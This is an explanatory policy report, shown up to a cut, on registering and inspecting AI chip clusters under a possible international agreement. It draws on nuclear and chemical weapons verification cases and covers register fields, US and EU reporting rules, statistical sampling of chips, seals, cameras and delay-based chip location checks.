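The 182 states do not include the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as having nuclear weapons: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five have voluntary agreements under which the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities.

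### Declaring missiles to a rival

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, declared their long-range nuclear forces directly to each other, with no international inspectorate. The main treaties were START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, and New START, in force from 2011 to 2026.

Each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with the coordinates of the bases and other facilities where it kept them. Diagrams showed the boundaries of the area inspectors could search. Under START I, each mobile missile had a unique identifier, and New START extended this to every long-range missile and heavy bomber. The parties exchanged complete data every six months. Between exchanges they notified each other of changes, usually within five days, and gave 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory. Each side could therefore follow an individual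 missile from production to destruction.

New START allowed each party 18 inspections a year: ten at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight at places such as storage sites and test ranges. Inspectors gave 32 hours' notice but named the base only after landing. At a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check.

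One missile per visit sounds like very little, but the hosts could not know which one the inspectors would choose. Suppose a state had understated the warheads on a fifth of its missiles. If inspectors chose at random, one check would have a 20% chance of finding a false figure, and ten checks would have:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

A small quota of inspections can therefore deter large-scale lying about declared missiles, but it does nothing about missiles that a state leaves out of the database. New START gave inspectors no right to visit undeclared places. To check that the other side's declaration was complete, each side relied on its national technical means, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's. The identifiers helped, because a missile found in the wrong place or without a number in the database would itself be evidence of cheating.

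By early 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 New START inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The arrangement broke down for political reasons before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation because of Western support for Ukraine, and the United States responded by withholding its own data.

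New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no successor with data exchanges or inspections appears to be in force. A separate 1988 agreement commits the United States and Russia to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving this notice. Each country can still watch the other's bases by satellite and still has the other's old declarations, which will become less accurate as missiles move and new ones enter service.

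### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Iraq declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, along with their fuel and some small laboratories. Inspectors visited regularly and found the accounts in order.

Iraq had not declared an industrial program to make material for nuclear weapons. It was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, and it had built a plant for this at Tarmiya and was building another. It was also developing centrifuges and designing a bomb. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter on routine visits. Some experts later estimated that Iraq had been one to two years from having enough material for a bomb.

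Routine safeguards exposed none of this. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers and ordered Iraq to declare everything. Its first declarations left out the enrichment program. An Iraqi defector described the electromagnets to the Americans, and American satellite images showed trucks moving large objects between sites. In June 1991 inspectors caught up with the trucks and photographed them while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program the next month but hid much of its centrifuge work until 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan.

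Investigators then learned that Iraq had also planned to use its declared material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it had begun a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors could respond. Iraq had declared that fuel correctly. A register shows what a state had at the last check, and a state ready to break the treaty openly can start with the material it has declared.

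### North Korea in 1992

North Korea's initial report, in May 1992, was longer than many observers expected. It listed the reactor at Yongbyon, two larger reactors under construction and a factory-sized building, which North Korea called a radiochemical laboratory, for separating plutonium from used fuel. North Korea also declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods on a single occasion in 1990.

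Inspectors took plutonium samples and wiped surfaces in the laboratory. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium already present, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. If *t* is the number of years since then:

americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1

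The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date, but they indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium that had supposedly come from it.

Inspectors working at a declared site showed that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, but they couldn't tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste stores at Yongbyon that might hold the answer. North Korea had not declared them and had tried to disguise them. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear program, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency referred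 the case to the Security Council but never established the full history of the program.

### South Africa after 1991

South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and sent its initial report that October. The report listed the country's facilities and nuclear material, including a stock of highly enriched uranium. It left out that much of this uranium had come from six nuclear weapons, which South Africa had taken apart before the safeguards agreement took effect.

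The report was not false, since a state has to declare the material it has now, not what the material was used for before. But the IAEA's member states wanted to know whether the report covered the whole stock. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it should have produced. At first the result didn't quite match the declared amount, and it was hard to tell whether uranium was missing or had gone out with the plant's waste. South Africa provided records and let inspectors visit places it had not declared. In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

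Six months later President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the weapons. The IAEA returned, examined what remained of the program, including the shafts dug for underground tests, and concluded that South Africa had accounted for the material and ended the program.

This is the most encouraging of the four cases because inspectors established with reasonable confidence that the uranium inventory was complete. To do that, they needed long production records, a plant that had closed and a government that wanted them to succeed. But even with a complete inventory, the public learned about the bombs only because the government chose to disclose them. Similarly, a complete list of chips would not show which models their owners had trained on them.

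### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The convention requires states to declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) their chemical weapons and the places where they made and stored them. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW verified the destruction of all these chemicals and of the 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

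Inspectors soon found gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration. They raised 26 issues with the government from 2014 onward, and the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 19 as still open in May 2026. Some involved potentially large quantities of chemical weapons. For more than a decade, the inspectors knew that the declaration was probably incomplete but could not find what was missing.

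The OPCW made much faster progress after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. By May 2026 it had information that more than 100 places might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons program, in addition to the 26 locations that Syria had declared. Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought that at least four might be declarable. That is too few visits to estimate how many of the suspected sites will turn out to be declarable, particularly because inspectors went to some of the highest-priority places first.

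That month a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets on Syria's coast and in the center of the country. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June the new government added a production facility and two storage sites to the declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs. The search continues, and in early November a team identified more equipment that was probably part of the weapons program, according to SANA, the Syrian state news agency.

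Syria's new government has strong reasons to help, and it has handed over more than 100,000 documents and let inspectors interview people who worked on the program. Even so, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from one location before the OPCW could account for them, and poor security forced inspectors to leave the country for several weeks. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate. A government can fail to give a complete account because its predecessor hid or destroyed the records, and an AI authority could face the same problem if chips had changed hands several times before a treaty took effect.

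### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Several features of these systems would carry over to AI quite easily. An authority could ask for a map of each site and a description of every building on it. It could require states to declare new data centers when construction begins, give each chip an identifier, and require notice when a chip moves. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because inspectors don't have to allow for losses in pipes or a 1% error on the scales, so if a state declares 8,000 chips and inspectors find 7,990, ten are missing.

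The inspection workload could also be similar to the IAEA's, at least if the register covered only large data centers. The IAEA visits each of 1,400 locations about twice a year. An agency of that size could inspect several hundred large data centers, but visiting 10,000 small clusters as often would take about 20,000 visits a year.

The biggest difference is the evidence that past activity leaves behind. Uranium and plutonium contaminate the places where people handle them, and their composition reflects what happened to them. Inspectors used that composition to date North Korea's plutonium, and they have found nuclear material at undeclared places in Iran long after the work there had ended. A chip carries no comparable physical record of the models it has trained. The operator's logs and power bills may show how heavily it used the chips, but an operator can delete or falsify its own records.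 Two hours' notice works in a nuclear plant because nobody can remove every trace of uranium in that time, whereas deleting files may take minutes.

Nuclear inspectors also benefit because few people have an innocent reason to own an enrichment plant. If they find one that a state hasn't declared, an innocent explanation is unlikely. AI chips, by contrast, are commercial goods that universities, banks and film studios buy for ordinary work. A treaty could make any undeclared cluster above the size limit a violation whatever its purpose, as MIRI's draft does. But many of the violations would then be mistakes by businesses that hadn't understood the rule, and inspectors would have to pick out the few serious ones.

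Disarmament is also harder to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons. South Africa could dismantle its weapons and show inspectors the uranium, and they could compare the amount with what the plant had produced. Inspectors can't make the same comparison for model weights, because copying a file uses up no material that they could later find missing.

The comprehensive nuclear system mostly binds states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, while an AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China, the two leaders in AI. Both are among the five states that place only selected facilities under IAEA safeguards. The United States has opened its missile bases to a rival's inspectors under START I and New START, but China has never joined such a treaty.

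## What each entry in an AI register would contain

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues contains the fullest published list of what a state would report. For every covered chip cluster, the state would give the location, the type and number of AI chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and the interconnects (the network equipment that lets the chips exchange data). A company that runs a large data center probably already keeps most of this information for accounting, insurance and maintenance.

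| Field | Question it answers | Records that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where should inspectors go? | Coordinates, site map, building permit, lease |
| Chip type | How fast is each chip? | Purchase order, manufacturer's specification |
| Quantity | How much computing could the site do? | Delivery notes, equipment inventory |
| Serial numbers | Are these the same chips as last time, and who bought them? | Manufacturer's shipping list, readings from the chips' own software |
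| Interconnects | Which chips could work together on one training run? | Network diagrams, invoices for switches and cables |

Chip type and quantity together give the site's capacity. Scher and colleagues measure it in total processing performance (TPP), a unit from American export controls:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × number of bits in each number multiplied

An H100 can do about 495 trillion of these steps a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Its TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers, because it does twice as many steps on numbers half as long. To convert any mixture of chips into H100-equivalents, the authority would add up their TPP and divide by 15,840.

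Each entry would list the chips' serial numbers, because a count alone is easy to cheat. Suppose a state moves 5,000 working chips from a declared site to a hidden one and replaces them with 5,000 broken chips of the same type. The serial numbers at the declared site would no longer match the register, even though the count would. Serial numbers would also help the authority find undeclared chips. If a manufacturer's records show that it shipped 30,000 chips to a country and only 25,000 of those serial numbers are in the register, the authority can ask about 5,000 specific chips and knows who bought them.

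The words "where available" weaken this requirement. A state could leave the column blank for older chips and say the paperwork had been lost, which would sometimes be true. A stricter rule would require the state to explain each missing number and let inspectors attach a tag on their first visit.

### Updates, transfers and broken chips

Each state would submit its first register within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. Before moving AI chips, within the country or across a border, it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the authority's approval. Scher and colleagues want the authority to routinely approve transfers between members and normally refuse transfers to non-members. Inspectors could watch any move. For an international move, both governments would agree with the authority on the route, who has custody in transit and how to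 confirm receipt. In an emergency, a state could move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

With both notices and full updates, the authority can check one against the other:

new count = old count + arrivals − departures − certified destructions

This is the same bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors use, except that the two sides should match exactly.

Broken and surplus chips would stay on the register as working chips until the authority had overseen their destruction and received a certificate. Otherwise a state could declare 1,000 working chips faulty and install them elsewhere. The draft also bans selling parts from scrapped chips without permission.

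These rules would create a lot of paperwork at a big site. If 5% of 20,000 chips failed each year, the operator would have to send away about 19 a week and give 14 days' notice for each. Operators would probably save up broken chips and send them in batches. The authority could also give standing approval for shipments to a particular repair depot, as long as the site and the depot both reported the serial numbers.

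The notices also don't cover rewiring. An operator can change a data center's network without moving any chips, and because that isn't a transfer, the change might not reach the register for 90 days. But 1,000 H100-equivalents need only 12 days to reach the prohibited level of training. Scher and colleagues also propose continuous monitoring inside declared sites, which might catch the change. An agreement without such monitoring would need a separate notice for major network changes.

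### A worked entry

A hypothetical data center, Site A, has 20,000 H100s in four halls. The state lists it in the first register, on day 120 of the agreement.

| Field | Declaration for Site A, day 120 |
|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates and a map showing halls 1 to 4 |
| Chip type | Nvidia H100, TPP of 15,840 each |
| Quantity | 20,000 |
| Serial numbers | List of 20,000, with hall and rack |
| Interconnects | One high-speed network joining all four halls |

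The site then receives 5,000 chips of a newer type, each assumed to have a TPP of 39,600, or 2.5 H100-equivalents. Later it sends 300 of its H100s to a repair depot, and a different company takes over as operator. The table shows what happens to the chips through the first 90-day update.

| Day | Event | Chips at Site A | Chips at Site A and depot | H100-equivalents at Site A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
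| 120 | First declaration | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 130 | Notice: 5,000 new chips to arrive | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 144 | New chips arrive | 25,000 | 25,000 | 32,500 |
| 150 | Notice: 300 H100s to leave for repair | 25,000 | 25,000 | 32,500 |
| 164 | The 300 reach the depot | 24,700 | 25,000 | 32,200 |
| 180 | New operator takes over | 24,700 | 25,000 | 32,200 |
| 210 | Updated register | 24,700 | 25,000 | 32,200 |

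The number of chips at the site has risen by about 24% and its capacity by 61%, so a register that recorded only the number of chips would miss most of the growth in capacity.

The transfer notice for the new chips would give their type, serial numbers, origin and planned hall. The authority would already know about them, because the draft also requires monitoring of new chips from the factory until they reach a declared cluster.

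The 300 chips at the depot are still on the register. Because 300 H100s in one place are far above the limit of 16, the depot must also be declared, so a repair company could need its own entry. Suppose it repairs 280 chips and gives up on 20. After another notice, the 280 return to Site A, which then has 24,980. The total on the register stays at 25,000 until the authority certifies that the other 20 have been destroyed, and then falls to 24,980. If the manufacturer supplies replacements instead of repairing the originals, the replacements have different serial numbers and need their own notice.

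The change of operator doesn't affect the count, and the state wouldn't have to report it under Article V, since the article doesn't require states to say who runs a site and no chips have moved. The authority would presumably find out anyway, because another part of the draft can require the operator to declare what the chips are doing. But an inspector who arrived on day 190 with only the register could have the name of a company that had left.

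### Fields about who uses the chips and how

The five fields describe hardware. To judge how it is used, the authority would need more fields, and the operator's name is the easiest to collect. The entry would need to name the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the company that runs them separately, because these may be three different firms. Leases, equipment contracts and company registers would support these details. This information rarely changes, so notice within a few days of any change would be enough.

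Customers are harder to list because a large cloud company has so many, most of whom rent very little computing. The register could name only those who rent more than a set amount. An advisory on Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' articles, suggests that even companies in the industry have lacked some of this information. Those that only hosted their tenants' servers may have assumed that American export controls didn't concern them. The advisory tells them to find out which chips they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose.

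Power capacity gives a rough ceiling on the number of chips a site could hold. At 1.2 kilowatts per H100, the rate implied by Scher and Thiergart's estimate, the original 20,000 chips at Site A would need 24 megawatts. A 40-megawatt connection would leave room for about 13,000 more H100s. The site's contract with the grid company would be evidence of the declared capacity, and its electricity bills would show how much of that capacity it was using. Newer chips may each need more power, so the authority would have to calculate the ceiling for the types installed.

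A declaration of workloads would state what the chips are computing. This field would reveal the most and go out of date the fastest, and Scher and colleagues deal with it outside the register. Under their proposal, the state would report the training code and data and an estimate of the total computation before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The authority could also require operators to declare everything else their chips do and could rerun some of those jobs to check the declarations.

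Keeping workloads separate from the register makes sense. Chips may stay in one building for years, while jobs start and finish every hour. The officials who check serial numbers also don't need to see training data.

Planned expansion is the most useful addition if the agreement is meant to give warning, because under Article V a state does not have to declare a new data center until 14 days before the first chips arrive. The Additional Protocol covers plans for the next ten years, which would be far too long for companies that may not know which chips they will buy next year. But states could use construction permits and orders for grid connections to forecast one or two years ahead.

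### Matching the fields to the agreement

An authority shouldn't collect all of this just because it might be useful. Each extra field reveals more information, someone has to keep it accurate, and a mistake in it can look like cheating. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the fields among three of the proposed purposes.

| Field | Warning of large runs | Limit on training | Control of chip transfers |
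|---|---|---|---|
| Location, chip type and quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serial numbers | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Interconnects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customers | Those planning large runs | Those training models | Only if renting counts as a transfer |
| Power capacity and planned expansion | Yes | Power capacity | No |
| Workloads | Planned runs above the agreed size | Yes | No |

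An agreement to give warning doesn't need serial numbers, because losing track of 300 chips out of 25,000 would hardly matter. Under a halt with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, 300 missing H100s could perform that much computation in about 39 days, on the draft's assumptions. An agreement on transfers requires tracking individual chips but gives little reason to record what they compute.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a much lighter arrangement for an earlier stage, which they describe as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. Once a year, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other the purpose, capabilities and hardware of each of their "high-consequence" AI systems, and the locations and capacities of the data centers. They would not share model weights or algorithms. Both would also give notice of training runs and deployments above agreed sizes. Other countries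 could volunteer less information, such as the number of data centers and large models above a threshold.

This exchange requires much less information about hardware than Article V does. It leaves out serial numbers, interconnects and notice of chip movements. But it requires more information about software, because Article V doesn't cover what AI systems can do. That might make the exchange harder to agree on, since satellites can already photograph a rival's largest data centers, while the capabilities of an unreleased model may be secret. Governments that want a modest start could exchange only the locations and capacities.

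A yearly exchange would also go out of date quickly. If a company installed 1,000 H100s the day after an exchange, the chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP before the next one, more than training GPT-4 required. The advance notice of large runs is supposed to cover this, but without inspections the other side would have to trust it.

### What governments already collect

Several governments have required, or proposed requiring, companies to report data centers or computing clusters. All these reports go to the company's own government or to the European Union, so they provide little evidence about whether rival governments would exchange the information. But the reporting rules show which fields officials thought they could get.

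The closest precedent for an AI register was US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department settled on a definition, the order covered clusters in a single data center with fast internal links and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is the capacity of about 50,000 H100s working with 8-bit numbers, more than 3,000 times the MIRI limit.

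The US Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to major AI developers and computing providers, and had received the first answers by September 2024, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The department doesn't seem to have published the answers, so outsiders can't tell how complete they were.

That month the department proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on large clusters and training runs, including those planned for the next six months. Companies with nothing to report would have had to say so each quarter, according to the summary in AGORA (2024), an archive of AI laws and policies. An AI register should require the same of states. If a state sends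 no notice for three months, nothing may have changed, or someone may have forgotten to report a change. A signed statement that nothing has changed removes this ambiguity and makes a later excuse harder to believe.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, according to Freshfields' *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the proposal apparently never became a final rule.

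The European Union runs a register of data centers, but its purpose is to save energy. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, operators must report every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power demand, enough for roughly 400 H100s. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. They cover the location, owner, operator, floor area, power capacity, and use of energy and water. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The EU publishes totals by country but keeps the entries for individual sites confidential.

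An AI authority could use some of these entries as a first list of buildings to ask about, but they don't give the type or number of AI chips. Participation in the first round was also far from complete, even though the law required it and few operators probably had anything sinister to hide. Companies may not have known about the rule or had the figures. An authority with a much lower size threshold for reporting should expect the same problem on a larger scale, at least in the first year.

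The newest American rule mainly concerns customers. It is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. As an interim final rule, it applies while the department is still taking comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

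Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced American AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of these places. The threshold is 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by TechCrunch that this equals about 750 H100s, and the arithmetic agrees:

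12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

That is about 47 times the MIRI limit. On MIRI's assumptions, a customer who rented exactly this much could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days but would need more than four years to reach 10^26. The threshold therefore hinders training at today's frontier but leaves plenty of room to train smaller models.

Companies must keep their own registers to comply with the rule, though the rule itself doesn't create one. Exporters must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If the center refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). After delivery, a data center needs a license if it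 begins to provide computing above the threshold to a restricted customer, even though no chip has moved. Centers that did so before the rule have 90 days from its effective date to obtain a license.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see. A data center can rely on this exemption only if it knows what its customer is computing, so even a rule based on ownership and capacity requires some information about workloads.

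The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The interconnects field would record something close to this. The threshold also leaves an opening for compute structuring, which means splitting rentals to stay below a limit. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of four unconnected data centers would have 44 million TPP in total but only 11 million at each, which is apparently below the threshold. An authority could spot this if its register listed large customers and it added up their rentals across sites.

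The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the American government thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which Katten describes as monthly.

In the same month, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, according to The Vanguard USA. Each figure can be used to check the other. A site with 10,000 H100s should draw about 12 megawatts when the chips are busy. If the owner declares that many but the site regularly draws 24 megawatts, the building may hold other equipment or twice as many chips as declared.

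## Checking that a declared site is as described

On day 121 of the agreement, inspectors arrive at Site A, the hypothetical data center from the worked entry. The register lists 20,000 H100s in four halls, and the inspectors have a map and every chip's serial number. Scher and Thiergart think such visits are technically feasible today because they require people, cameras and permission to enter rather than new hardware. MIRI's *Summary* of their work compares the arrangement to the START missile treaty. Inspectors would count the chips, look for signs of tampering, examine the site's security and install cameras, while the host kept screens and unrelated equipment out of sight.

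### Comparing the building with its plans

Inspectors should check the building before they count the chips, because even a perfect count in four halls would miss any chips in a fifth. At nuclear plants, the IAEA calls this step design information verification. Inspectors walk through the plant to see whether it matches the design information the state supplied. They prefer to begin during construction, when they can still see pipes and foundations that concrete will later cover. They return during the plant's working life, especially after the operator has altered something. In some plants they have used laser scanners to record the shape of a room, so that software can detect changes since the last visit.

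North Korea's case shows why inspectors look at how a site was built. In 1992 North Korea let inspectors into one of the suspected waste stores at Yongbyon. They saw a one-story building and were told it had no basement. American satellite photographs taken during construction showed a lower floor, which workers had since buried.

At a data center, inspectors could compare the building's outside measurements with those of the rooms inside. If a wall is 120 meters long and the rooms behind it add up to 105, they would ask to see the other 15. They could also follow the power cables and cooling pipes, which are harder to disguise than a door. If the four halls and their cooling draw 24 megawatts but the meter at the grid connection shows 30, the other 6 megawatts would be enough for 5,000 more H100s. A hidden room with its own generators wouldn't appear on that meter, but it would still have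 to get rid of its heat.

Most data centers in a first register would already be built, so inspectors would have only the owner's drawings and their own measurements. Inspectors could watch new ones being built if the treaty required states to declare a site when construction began.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't count H100s by looking down an aisle. A server usually holds eight of them under large heat sinks, and inspectors would have to switch it off and open it to read their labels. Site A has 2,500 such servers. The operator's software can report every serial number in minutes, but the operator controls the software and could falsify the report. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that inspectors physically confirm a random sample of the chips on the list.

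Nuclear inspectors use a standard approximation to decide how large a sample should be:

n = N(1 − b^(1/x))

Here N is the number of items listed, x is the number missing, and b is the risk the authority will accept of failing to detect the fault. If inspectors check n of N chips at random, each missing chip has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all x are left out is about (1 − n/N)^x. Setting that equal to b and solving for n gives the formula, which slightly overstates the number of checks needed.

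Suppose 200 of the 20,000 chips are absent and the authority accepts a 5% chance of finding none of the gaps:

n = 20,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/200)) ≈ 298

So about 298 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers and shows how long the missing chips would take to reach the level of training that the MIRI draft prohibits, using the draft's assumptions about speed.

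| Chips absent from Site A | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time for the absent chips to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 | 6 days |
| 200 | 298 | 58 days |
| 20 | 2,783 | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 19,000 | 32 years |

Sampling is therefore much better at finding large thefts than small ones. That suits a treaty in which only large numbers of chips matter, but what matters is the absolute number missing, which can be a tiny share of the chips at a large site. At a site with 100,000 chips, finding that 200 were missing would take nearly 1,500 checks. A state could also take 20 chips from each of 50 sites like Site A. With 298 checks at each site, inspectors would have only a 26% chance of finding a gap at any given site. They would almost certainly find several gaps across the 50 sites, but each would look like a clerical error unless somebody compared the results.

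The sample has to be random by chip or by server. The 298 chips would be spread over about 280 servers. Inspectors may be tempted to open only 38 servers and read all eight labels in each, which would also give about 300 chips with far less work. That would have only about a 32% chance of exposing the removal of 25 whole servers, which is the easiest way for a state to remove 200 chips. The inspectors would need to open 283 servers, which at 15 minutes each is about 70 hours of work, or two long days for four teams.

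Inspectors should also choose which serial numbers to check after they arrive, so that the host can't prepare those servers in advance, and stop all chip movements until they finish. A missing chip would be a reason to ask for the paperwork and enlarge the sample, but it wouldn't prove a violation, since the chip might be on its way to the repair depot.

### Finding chips that aren't on the list

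Even a large sample can include only chips that the state has listed. If Site A had another 5,000 undeclared H100s in the same four halls, inspectors could check all 20,000 listed serial numbers and find every one without detecting the extra chips.

To find undeclared chips, inspectors also need to sample rack positions. With four servers to a rack, the declared chips fill 625 racks. Suppose the floor plan has room for 800, and the state says the other 175 positions are empty or hold ordinary equipment. If 25 of the 800 positions held undeclared AI servers, with 800 chips in total, inspectors would need to open 91 positions at random to have a 95% chance of opening at least one of the 25, by the same formula. They would record what they found at each position and look for it in the register. They could do better by walking past all 800 positions and concentrating on racks that were supposed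 to be empty.

Inspectors have to check the floor plan before they sample rack positions, because the sample covers only rooms on the plan. Finding chips in another building depends on intelligence work and other searches.

### Seals, cameras and return visits

Inspectors' count of the chips at a site could be out of date by the next morning if someone took 200 chips away by truck. Scher and Thiergart suggest continuous monitoring if routine visits would be too infrequent to catch this.

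Seals are the cheapest kind of check. They show whether somebody has opened a door or a case, but they don't lock it. One type that the IAEA uses is a loop of optical fibers whose ends meet in a small plastic body. Closing the body cuts some of the fibers at random, so light shining through the loop makes a pattern that is very hard to reproduce. Inspectors photograph the pattern and compare it with the photograph on their next visit.

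Seals work well on equipment nobody needs to touch, such as a store of spare chips or a hall the operator has shut down. They are much less practical on working servers. At the failure rate used earlier, technicians at Site A would break about 19 seals a week, and someone would have to replace each one.

Cameras at the doors and loading bays would interfere less. Missile control provides a precedent. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and examined vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to watch for because, although an eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms and needs a trolley, one person can carry a single H100 in a bag. The cameras would therefore have to cover the racks too, or guards would have to search people on the way out.

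These checks depend on the host's continuing consent. Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022, and the agency later said it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made. An AI authority in that position could at least recount the declared chips and compare their serial numbers with the old list, but it could not tell whether unlisted chips had been brought in and removed in the meantime.

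On a return visit, inspectors would compare the building with their earlier photographs and scans, check the seals, review the recordings and draw a new random sample. They would also look for changes that don't involve moving chips, such as new network cables between halls.

### Checking a location from a distance

Visits take time and people, so several groups have proposed that chips confirm their own locations over the internet. Each chip would hold a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages, and the authority would hold a matching public key with which it can check the signature. The authority would also run servers in known places. The test has three steps:

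1. A server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Because no signal travels faster than light, the time puts a ceiling on the distance:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200,000 km a second in optical fiber, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the request comes from at most 100 km away. A cautious authority would allow 150 km, because a cheat could use a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second.

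Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip supposed to be in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. If the chip answered a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it would be within 500 km of the server by fiber. The nearest part of mainland China or Hainan is roughly 2,000 km away, and an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fiber. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judged in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that delay-based methods looked the most promising. Satellite navigation would be more precise outdoors, but its signals are weak inside buildings and fairly easy to fake.

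Delays make the location estimate less precise. Cables rarely run straight, busy equipment holds up messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A cheater can also add delay, but the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that this only enlarges the area where the chip could be, which would look suspicious. The authority could repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

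Locating a chip to within 20 miles is good enough for export controls, where officials mostly want to know which country it is in. It is much less useful for an international register, where the main worry is that a state will hide chips on its own territory. A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers more than 3,000 square kilometers, so it could contain both Site A and a secret data center. The authority could put its own server inside Site A, but then the time the chip takes to sign a response would matter more than the length of the cable. Every 0.1 milliseconds of uncertainty in the signing time adds 10 km of uncertainty to the chip's distance from the server.

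### Stolen keys and older chips

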